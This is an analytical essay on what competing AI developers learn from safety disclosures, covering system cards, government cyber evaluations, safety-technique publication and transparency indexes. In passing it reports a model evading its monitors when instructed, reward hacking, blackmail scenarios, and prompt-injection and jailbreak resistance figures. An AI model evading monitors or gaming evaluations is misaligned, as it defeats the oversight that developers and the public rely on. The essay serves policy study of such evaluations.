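OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model. A rival could therefore buy access and run its own tests, subject to the safeguards that apply to customers.

Some of the raw scores in the card measure safety. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads, up from 96.23% for an earlier model. A rival with an account could run its own attacks on the model and get a similar figure. Hacking scores are harder to reproduce. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted two days before the release, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into hacking, and that only a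 small group of testers would at first have access for advanced security work. These restrictions would make it hard for an ordinary customer to repeat the ExploitBench test.

The customer could still measure how well Astra writes code and use that to make a rough guess at its hacking ability. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, regards hacking ability as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

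A rival also learns less from a perfect score than it might seem, because the score shows only that the model is at least as good as the test can measure. Harder tests separate models better. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking skills, reports success on 63% of its easy challenges, 30% of its medium ones, 39% of its hard ones and none of its "elite" ones. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide.

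OpenAI's Critical rating is easier to compare across companies than a score on a private test. A model gets the rating if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a broad goal. A rival can ask whether its own best model can do either. It could not easily determine the rating of OpenAI's model through an ordinary account, for the same reason that it could not repeat the hacking scores.

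OpenAI compares Astra with earlier models, so a rival that has already tested GPT-5.6 Sol can use the reported difference to estimate how Astra would do on the rival's own tests. In Irregular's test of complete attack scenarios, for instance, average success rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. For ordinary tasks, a rival could pay for both models and compare them directly.

Evaluators usually try to get a model's best performance by giving it tools, more time or several attempts, and by switching off its safeguards. OpenAI disclosed that its published exploit results came from a less restricted version of Astra than the default. Readers need to know how a test was run to interpret its result, because a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard. A rival can also use these details to get more out of its own models, and it would not learn them by paying for access to the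 tested model.

Customers encounter some safeguards directly, such as refusals and paused tasks. They do not see the encryption of saved copies of the model, the monitors that alert staff to suspicious behaviour, or the tests a model must pass before employees can use it. A rival learns from the card that these exist and that monitoring customers' use of tools has a "significant compute cost". OpenAI also reports that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to, so a rival learns of both a weakness in the safeguards and an ability of the model.

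Of these disclosures, internal use is the one a rival is least likely to discover through an account. OpenAI reports that it gave staff access to Astra as a coding agent after an initial period of restricted use, and that it replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to compare Astra's behaviour with Sol's. A competitor could infer that AI agents do a considerable amount of work inside OpenAI, though not how much they speed up research.

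A rival can also buy access to a model and learn things that no system card reveals. It can ask the model anything the safeguards allow, and may try to train a competing model on the answers, which is called distillation. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation for GPT-6.2.

### An outside test without safeguards

AISI's test of the two Astra models shows how much an evaluator can add to what customers are able to find out. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to break in without human help and with their cyber safeguards disabled. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

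| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time to succeed | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A rival that saw only the success rates could not tell the two Astra models apart. The newer one's median time was about 36% of the older one's, and its median cost was about 39%. Since OpenAI released the models 75 days apart, a rival can use these figures to estimate how quickly OpenAI is improving, although one network is a small sample.

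AISI said the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. Zero Energy fits the second part of the definition well, since the models had to devise an attack on a hardened target by themselves. But the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so the test does not show that the models could break into any well-run company.

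OpenAI had already announced the rating for GPT-6 Astra in September. AISI added independent confirmation, which makes the warning more believable, and a price, which makes the capability easier to compare. The institute expects to test other developers' models. If it uses the same network, rivals could compare their models on a common scale, which is harder with tests that each company designs and runs itself.

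### Models that rivals cannot buy

Reports on unreleased models reveal the most, because rivals have no product to test. OpenAI disclosed steadily more detail about Astra in the month before its release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, contains no scores. The company wrote that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, and that Astra had made significant advances in coding and cybersecurity.

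"Cannot rule out" is a weaker claim than "above the threshold". In the earlier example, a developer that allowed for 10 points of error might say "cannot rule out" whenever the score was above 70, so rivals could only place the score within a range of 30 points instead of 20. Even so, rivals learned 27 days before the release that OpenAI had an upcoming model that might be in a higher category than any it had sold.

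On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating and published test results. In an update on its training pause, it also said that it had restarted a large run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. The update is about safety practices, but competitors can also learn from it when OpenAI resumed work on stronger models, which a customer could not have learned from Astra itself.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a full system card for Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from general sale. The card described a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) reported that the card ran to 244 pages and that only selected companies, such as Microsoft and Apple, had access to the model. Anthropic said it restricted access because Mythos was too good at finding unknown security flaws. Microsoft also develops AI models, so the restriction did not keep Mythos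 away from every potential competitor.

Everyone else had to rely on the card, which contained enough to measure Anthropic's lead. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) compared Mythos's scores in the card with the best results Anthropic listed for competitors. Mythos led in 17 of 18 comparisons, by a median of 13.1 points. A statement that Mythos had crossed a danger threshold in hacking would not have revealed the size of this lead, since many of the benchmarks had little to do with the reason for holding the model back.

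Rivals also learned how Anthropic was using the model. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that the company had come to use Mythos "quite broadly", often with less frequent human involvement than with earlier models. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the card, dates the first internal use of an early version to 24 February, six weeks before publication. A competitor could therefore estimate how long Anthropic had been using a model that outsiders could not buy. Rivals learned much less about how to build such a model, because the description of the training data covers only broad categories such as public internet text and synthetic data.

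AISI partly checked Anthropic's account. Mythos was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos, which performed better and became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. An exact score for an unfinished model can go out of date before the developer releases it.

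By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had roughly caught up with Anthropic's Mythos in AISI's hacking tests, with a success rate of 71.4% on expert tasks. OpenAI had probably done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before the Mythos card appeared, so this result is not good evidence that the card helped OpenAI or made it hurry.

### What developers use internally

The Mythos card described a model that its developer was already using internally. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, argue that outsiders need regular information about such models, because the models may write code for their successors, generate training data or carry out safety research. A flaw in one model could affect later ones before anyone outside the company had used the flawed model.

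They propose disclosures about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance, and consider what competitors could learn from each. Describing where a model fits into the training process could expose a proprietary workflow or suggest a use that rivals had not thought of. Details of model families could reveal a new training run long before release. If a developer reported a large shift of computing power towards internal use, competitors might feel they had to speed up their own AI research. This concern is similar to the one in the race models.

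Charnock and colleagues think that developers can deal with most of these risks by publishing summaries and sharing the details with trusted outsiders. They point out that Anthropic had already disclosed an average fourfold increase in staff productivity from using Mythos. A rival could find that figure as alarming as a report on computing power, so a disclosure is not necessarily harmless just because a company has made it.

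For developers unwilling to publish everything, they recommend starting with four disclosures: which worrying behaviours the developer monitors and how it would respond, what safeguards it uses, what share of the changes to its training process human experts review, and broadly how its internal models differ in capability from its public ones. The first three are mostly about safety practices. The fourth shows rivals how much unreleased progress the developer has made, even if it mentions "step changes" only in general terms, so it probably deserves more protection than the others.

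Disclosures about governance could also make rivals more or less careful. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers may improve their practices to be seen as "best in class" when a competitor shows that it does better. But a developer might also cite a competitor's weaker rules as a reason not to improve its own.

### What rivals could have worked out anyway

One counterargument is that competitors already know roughly how capable each other's models are. They can buy the products, read public benchmarks and follow outside evaluators. One such evaluator, AISI, says it has studied more than 30 frontier systems. It also estimates how far models with downloadable weights lag behind the best closed ones. AISI put that gap at 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests and has since found smaller gaps.

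Rivals usually learn little from published test scores for released models, because they can test those models themselves. If a rival's own tests place a model's score between 80 and 90, it learns nothing from the statement "above 80", and an exact score narrows its estimate by at most 10 points. The main exception is performance without safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot measure directly.

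The reply is weaker for unreleased models. A rival can extrapolate from earlier releases, but extrapolation fails when progress is unusually fast, which is when a disclosure reveals most. Suppose a developer's last model scored 60 and its models usually gain 10 to 20 points. Rivals would expect 70 to 80, so a score of 76 would hardly surprise them, but 95 would show that the developer was much further ahead than they thought. AISI cautioned that its estimate of the gap did not predict whether downloadable models would match the recent jumps by Mythos and GPT-5.5. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to resist AI models for much longer than it did, even though AISI had access to models before their release.

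### Ways to reveal less

A developer that wants rivals to know it tests carefully, but not how strong its models are, can limit its report to whether a model has crossed a threshold. This makes the report less credible, especially when it says the model is below the threshold. Saying that a model is above it usually has drawbacks for the developer, as when OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections. But it is also good advertising, and Ars Technica was openly sceptical of Anthropic's claim that Mythos was too capable to release.

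A developer that reports its model as below the threshold for extra safeguards avoids having to add them, and it can get that result by testing badly. Without a score, readers cannot tell whether the model was just below the threshold or far below it. Publishing the test methods but not the scores would let readers judge how hard the testers tried, but it would also show rivals how to get better results from their own models.

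Delaying publication also protects a developer, because rivals learn less about its current position from older scores. If OpenAI had waited three months to publish GPT-6 Astra's scores, the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra would already have been on sale. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest that a developer could immediately tell auditors and regulators which family an internal model belongs to, and tell the public a little later.

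During the delay, rivals and the public have to take the developer's word for what it found. A developer that chooses the length of the delay can also hold back bad news until it no longer matters, so a fixed period would be more credible. The developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the results immediately and the results later, which would prove that it had not altered them, though not that they were accurate. Delay is least suitable for urgent warnings. OpenAI said it published its August notice to be open with the public and with safety and security experts. Both groups would have had less time to prepare if it had waited for the release.

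The third option is to give the full results to a regulator or an independent evaluator in confidence. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they use their models, including to develop other models. Charnock and colleagues suggest using these channels, or confidentiality agreements with evaluators such as METR, for information that might intensify a race.

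A confidential report does not by itself increase a rival's trust, so the developer and the evaluator have to agree beforehand on what to publish. For Zero Energy, AISI could have announced only that both Astra models had succeeded in every completed run. That would still have supported the Critical rating, but it would have hidden the fall in cost from $429 to $168. Rivals would then have had to trust AISI's judgement on how difficult the test was and whether the cost was low enough to matter.

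An evaluator could conceal even more by publishing trends across many developers without naming their models. This would warn governments about rising danger, but no developer would gain a reputation for care, because readers could not tell whose tests were thorough. It might also fail to hide who made a large jump, because rivals can often guess which company built the strongest model when only a few could have.

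## What shared safety techniques give away

A developer could keep all its test results private and still help its rivals by publishing a safety technique. The technique may make a rival's models perform better. Its description may show how the developer builds its own systems. The technique may also make a rival's dangerous model seem safe enough to release when the rival would otherwise have held it back.

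### Training from human feedback

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly as safety research, because it can teach a system what people want when nobody can write the goal as a formula. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) showed that the method could be cheap, at least for simple tasks such as video games. It estimated that 5,000 human judgements would take about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

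Five years later, OpenAI's alignment team used the method on GPT-3, a language model that often failed to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked competing outputs, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce outputs that the second model scored highly.

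The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the original with 175 billion. Some of the gain came from imitating the written answers, but the contractors also preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time to a model trained only to imitate them. InstructGPT was also safer in some ways. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text provided, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

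These preferences show that InstructGPT was more useful, but not that it had more knowledge. It did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading and translation, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced this loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into InstructGPT's, and they published that fix too. In a response titled *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, one researcher pointed out that even people who cared only about capabilities should be interested in the work.

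Human-feedback training became central to commercial chatbots. *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that it made them possible, which made developers profitable and led to more capability research. It is unclear how much of this would have happened without the safety researchers. Imitating good example dialogues might have worked nearly as well, and ChatGPT succeeded partly because it was easy to use. Other companies would probably also have developed human-feedback training before long, in which case publication only gave them the method somewhat sooner.

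Whether such a gain makes a race more dangerous also depends on who gets it. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with public capabilities and maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.5 ahead in capability chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% risk of disaster. If a new technique adds 0.2 to everyone's capability, the gap and the risk stay the same. But if the leader already uses the technique and shares it with the laggard, the gap shrinks to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%.

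### How closely safety scores track capability

If safety and capability usually improved together, it would be hard to share one without the other. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the two were linked in 26 chat models. They gave each model a single capability score, a weighted combination of its results on a range of capability tests. They chose the weights to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71%. They then calculated the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their ranking on each safety test, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

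| What the safety test rewards | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Answering hard science questions, used in research on oversight | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Stating confidence accurately | Calibration error | 0.20 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −0.31 |
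| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so the first four safety tests were at least as closely tied to capability as ordinary capability tests were. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety tests they examined were closely tied to capability. They warn that developers can present a more capable model as a safer one, which they call safetywashing.

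Research on oversight is an example of how safety and capabilities work can merge. It aims to let people supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check unaided. But by 2024, according to Ren and colleagues, "oversight" increasingly referred to giving models feedback on each step of their reasoning and making them better at mathematics.

The correlations compare different models, so they cannot show what a technique does to any one model. Larger models score higher on ETHICS, but a technique that raises a model's ETHICS score might improve nothing else. The correlations are better evidence of what a published safety score reveals about a model's general capability. A strong negative correlation is as informative as a strong positive one, since a model that scores badly on a safety test because it knows a lot about biological weapons probably knows a lot in general.

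Later studies found weaker links, mostly because they tested how models behave rather than what they know. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Scores on two knowledge tests correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks, and −0.44 with refraining from blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. With about 40 models, the last two correlations were 0.34 and −0.16, though these changes could be due to chance. Models from different developers also differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar, so a developer's methods may affect safety independently of capability.

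### Techniques that cost performance

A safety technique that makes models weaker doesn't help a rival move faster. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took an ordinary language model that other researchers had trained to reason step by step, and trained it further on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful requests. One set of examples contained long reasoning, and the other a short fixed thought followed by a refusal.

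| Stage of training | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then safety examples with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Or short refusals instead | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but they left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. A developer could safely share this technique with a rival, but the rival would have little reason to use it. The techniques that give away the least are often those a developer in a race is least likely to adopt, unless a law or an agreement requires it.

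The size of the loss varies. In a model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, the examples with long reasoning lowered accuracy on GPQA by only one percentage point, perhaps because a related model had written them. But they also improved safety less, reducing harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) develops the same idea by rewriting safety examples to resemble what the model would produce. *SAVeR²* (2026) instead selects moderately difficult examples and uses verifiable rewards, and aims to improve safety without weakening reasoning.

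Researchers disagree about whether some loss of capability is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats the loss as unavoidable in its definition of the safety tax, while *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence does not justify that assumption. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge in 26 models, safety training made models refuse more questions but did not reduce the accuracy of the answers they gave.

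Sharing a method of safety training that doesn't reduce accuracy can help a rival. If the rival's current safety training lowers its models' accuracy by seven points, switching to the method would recover those points. The method wouldn't improve the performance of a rival that skips safety training, but it would remove one reason for skipping it.

Work on oversight and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, may or may not help make models more capable. OpenAI's monitors of internal activity, for instance, use computing power and do not by themselves improve a model's answers. But *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that interpretability can reveal ways to optimise a model. A reliable fix for reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly, would make models more useful as well as safer.

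### What a description reveals

A paper about a harmless technique can still give competitors useful information. Ouyang and colleagues reported how many prompts they used at each stage and what customers were asking GPT-3 to do. In one dataset, 45.6% of the prompts were requests to generate text, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% were requests for ideas. A competitor could use these figures to decide what to build and how many contractors to hire, whatever it thought of the method.

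Training data can reveal more than a description of a safety technique. Huang and colleagues started from a model that had gained almost 23 points of accuracy by imitating worked examples of reasoning. If a developer published thousands of safety examples written by its best model, a rival might learn something from the reasoning in them, even if every example ended in a refusal. Short, fixed refusals would reveal much less of that reasoning.

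Makers of self-driving cars have a similar worry. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes a 2025 study in which some interviewees feared that sharing crash data would expose the design of their machine-learning systems, because the way a company collects and labels data gives clues about that design. Others saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. A company would lose that advantage by sharing the knowledge, even if it removed design details first.

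### When a safety advance raises the risk

A safety technique that reveals nothing and does not improve performance can still make a race more dangerous if it leads developers to release systems they would otherwise have held back. Economists call this risk compensation. Suppose a developer can release a cautious version of its system, with a 1% risk of disaster, or a more powerful and riskier one. The developer would lose 100 in a disaster. The powerful version improves its chance of beating its rival, and that improvement is worth 15 in a moderate rivalry and 25 in a bitter one. The developer releases the powerful version if the extra risk adds less than that to its expected loss.

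| Risk of the powerful version | Risk the developer takes in a moderate rivalry | Risk it takes in a bitter rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 20% |
| 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

When a technique cuts the risk of the powerful version from 20% to 12%, the developer in the moderate rivalry switches to that version, which makes this rivalry twelve times as dangerous. In the bitter rivalry, the developer was already using the powerful version, so the same technique reduces the risk. The bitter rivalry is never safer than the moderate one, but safety advances start to help sooner there.

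Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in a fuller model, in which two states gain knowledge over time and each can respond to the other. In their example with low enmity, where one state starts ahead, both always use their most powerful technology if the risk is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, they use it only if the laggard catches up, and above 20% they never do. A safety technique that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would take both states from never using the technology to always using it. At higher enmity, these thresholds are higher.

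This applies to AI only if developers are holding something back. In 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI held back Astra for a time. Frontier safety frameworks can produce risk compensation by design, because they allow a developer to proceed with a dangerous model once its safeguards are good enough. The added risk may be small and the benefits large if the safeguards work as well as the developer thinks. But sharing safeguards that only appear to work that well could lead several developers to release models they would otherwise have held back.

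Stafford and colleagues suggest that it is sometimes better to wait to share a safety technique until it reduces the risk substantially, though they do not conclude that researchers should keep safety work secret. Researchers could also focus on making a less powerful version of the technology safe, so that competitors have a reason to choose it instead.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader might also share knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states racing towards a "transformative" form of AI. The idea comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers help other states with civilian nuclear energy and those states agree not to seek weapons. In the model, the leader passes on one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so its lead stays the same. The laggard does no research of its own. If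 either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

The leader is then sure to finish first, and the laggard gets a growing body of knowledge without doing the experiments itself. Accidents also become less common, because only the leader is experimenting and it shares only what it has already tried.

In one worked example, the bargain holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. At three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries. The bargain can hold at intermediate gaps like this when the final prize is large and ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race, sometimes without being offered anything. If they are worth too much, the bargain fails at every gap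 and both states race.

The leader cannot get the laggard to stop its research by paying it cash. If the leader paid in instalments, the laggard would fall further behind until the leader no longer had any reason to pay, and the laggard can foresee this, so it refuses. If the leader paid all at once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can survive even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly, because a little secret research by the laggard does not threaten the leader much and a large programme would be hard to hide.

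Here the leader gives away capability on purpose to make the race safer, whereas the usual worry is that capability will leak. But the model has only two competitors, and a third could take advantage of the laggard's restraint. A company that promises another not to develop a competing product could also break competition law, so the bargain suits governments better.

### Publishing or withholding

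For most techniques, developers have to decide whether to publish without getting anything in return. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects arguments on both sides. When developers keep safety work private, each has to repeat the others' work, and some release models without protections that a competitor has already invented. Outside researchers have to guess what the companies are working on, so they may duplicate it or wrongly assume that someone is already handling a problem.

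A developer that publishes its safety techniques loses the advantage of being the safest supplier and the first to comply if regulation tightens. Publishing may also help rivals improve their models' capabilities, even if they don't use the techniques for safety. Keeping a technique private might even slow a rival down, because the rival has to assign its own people to the problem. Those people would probably understand the result better than if they had copied it.

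Some reasons for secrecy have little to do with leakage. If a developer publishes a technique that works but costs too much to use, people may ask why the developer isn't using it. Publishing a problem without a solution also looks bad. A former OpenAI policy researcher told the essay's author that this kind of work was much harder to get approved.

Other accounts from inside the companies conflict. A former OpenAI employee wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished, while a researcher there said that most of its work on extreme risks was published. Google DeepMind reportedly introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Anthropic staff described a policy of publishing safety research even at a commercial cost, but said they weighed each case and that some work was not worth the effort of writing up. These accounts do not show how much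 useful safety knowledge rivals are missing.

### A test for a single technique

The arguments for and against publishing apply very differently to different techniques, so it makes more sense to judge each technique separately. A developer can ask who would gain from it, how much performance it adds, and what its description reveals.

The effect on performance is the easiest to measure. *SAVeR²* defines the safety tax as a model's drop in reasoning performance after safety training, and the same calculation shows a gain if performance rises. The developer should run the comparison on a freely available model similar to its rivals' models, and should include a version that already has ordinary safety training. Without that version, the comparison would miss the benefit to a rival whose model has already lost performance to safety training.

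To work out who gains, the developer has to consider whether the technique would help a laggard close the gap, and whether any rival is holding back a model that the technique would make releasable. For the description, it can ask what a competitor would learn from the paper if it never used the technique. Here is how four of the techniques above come out:

| Technique | Who gains most | Effect on performance | What publication reveals |
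|---|---|---|---|
| Human-feedback training, as OpenAI published it in 2022 | Developers with small models or little computing power | Large gain in usefulness | The full method and what customers wanted |
| Short fixed refusals | Developers whose models rarely refuse | Loss of 31 points in reasoning | Very little |
| Safety examples written by a developer's best model | Developers of similar models | Loss of 1 to 8 points in tests of one such dataset | Samples of how that model reasons |
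| Monitors of internal activity | Developers that need better monitoring before a release | No direct gain, and extra computing costs | Possibly some details of the model's design |

The monitors look like good candidates for sharing unless a rival is waiting for this safeguard before it releases a dangerous model. In that case, the developer would also need to know how often the monitors fail. Human-feedback training is the hardest case because it made the model both more truthful and a better product. OpenAI could have left out the figures on its customers without harming safety, but other developers needed the method itself to copy the improvement in truthfulness.

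## Checks on what developers report about their own safety

A developer's account of its testing, spending or restraint is harder to check than a published safety technique, which rivals can try on their own models. A careless developer also has much the same reasons as a careful one to give a favorable account. Rivals can compare the account with other developers' reports, the developer's past promises and what outsiders have found. There is very little direct evidence of what they conclude, because developers seldom say in public whether they believe one another, and the researchers who score their reports do not ask them.

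### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from training data to whistleblower protection. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then contest its scores.

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their main model's capabilities. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities because good results help to sell a model, while people harmed by the model could use published risks in a lawsuit. Few of the results are easy to check, because only two companies released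 the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, only IBM did so for its risk tests, and none did so for tests of safeguards.

The scores of individual companies complicate this picture:

| Company | Capability questions answered, out of 4 | Risk questions, out of 5 | Safeguard questions, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Google | 1 | 1 | 2 |
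| Meta | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 13 | 40% | 32% | 37% |

By this count, Anthropic and OpenAI document safety more fully than capability. Both published capability results but left out details such as how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, which no other company reported either. A rival could learn a fair amount about safety from these two companies' reports and almost nothing from xAI's. The scores cover 2025 models, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, which the companies have since replaced.

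The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Much of the drop may come from a stricter test, since the researchers wrote 55 new questions and left only nine unchanged. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for instance, stopped disclosing how much computing power it used for training.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades developers on how careful they are as well as how open. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and news reports on nine companies and survey answers from five of them. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta received a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

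All three leaders got their best grade for sharing information and their worst for their plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. This could mean they report fairly well on practices that the experts consider poor. But the information-sharing grade also depends on a company's stance on regulation and on whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. The experts also chose their own weights, so a reader cannot infer a particular fact from a grade.

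The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Wan and colleagues also rely mostly on the companies' own disclosures. A detailed but false report could therefore score well on both indexes.

### Promises compared with public evidence

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies on topics such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately, agreed on 76% of the scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

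The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%, while Apple, which signed a year later than most, scored 13%. All 16 reported on their models' capabilities, but 11 got no points for protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model.

A company could keep a commitment and still score zero, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish. For example, it could guard its weights well but say nothing about it. Points can also be weak evidence that a company kept a commitment. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for steps towards a commitment even when a company also did things that worked against it. The results are therefore better evidence of which promises rivals can check than of which companies kept their promises.

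Asking companies directly can produce more evidence. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies they assessed disclosed how they prevent theft of their models, partly because some published the information in response to the index. The two studies covered different companies and used different questions, so the difference between their results does not measure an improvement.

A promise to publish something by a fixed date is much easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed. According to the Future of Life Institute, neither had published one by June 2026, which looks like a clear breach. The institute's experts describe Z.ai as deferring to government guidance, and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey.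 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published frameworks, although the experts disagreed with much of what was in them.

### Broken promises, changed policies and missing evidence

Most gaps in safety reporting are harder to classify than a missing framework.

**Late and missing system cards.** In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Google said that its release was experimental, and OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Both companies had promised the White House that they would report on models more powerful than "the current industry frontier". GPT-4.1 needed a report if "current" meant 2023, but probably not if it meant the day of release, because OpenAI already had stronger models by then. Google also did not clearly miss a deadline under the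 commitment. California's SB 53 now requires such reports by law for new frontier models, so a missing one would be easier to call a breach.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days for work that had taken months with GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. OpenAI had not promised that tests would last a certain time, so it did not break a commitment by shortening them. Automated tests may be just as thorough, but a rival would need to see the tests to know.

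Timing can also matter more than length. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". If the model had been dangerous, staff would already have been using it. But OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside tests related to internal use, so a rival that marked it down for this answer would be penalizing it for disclosing the information.

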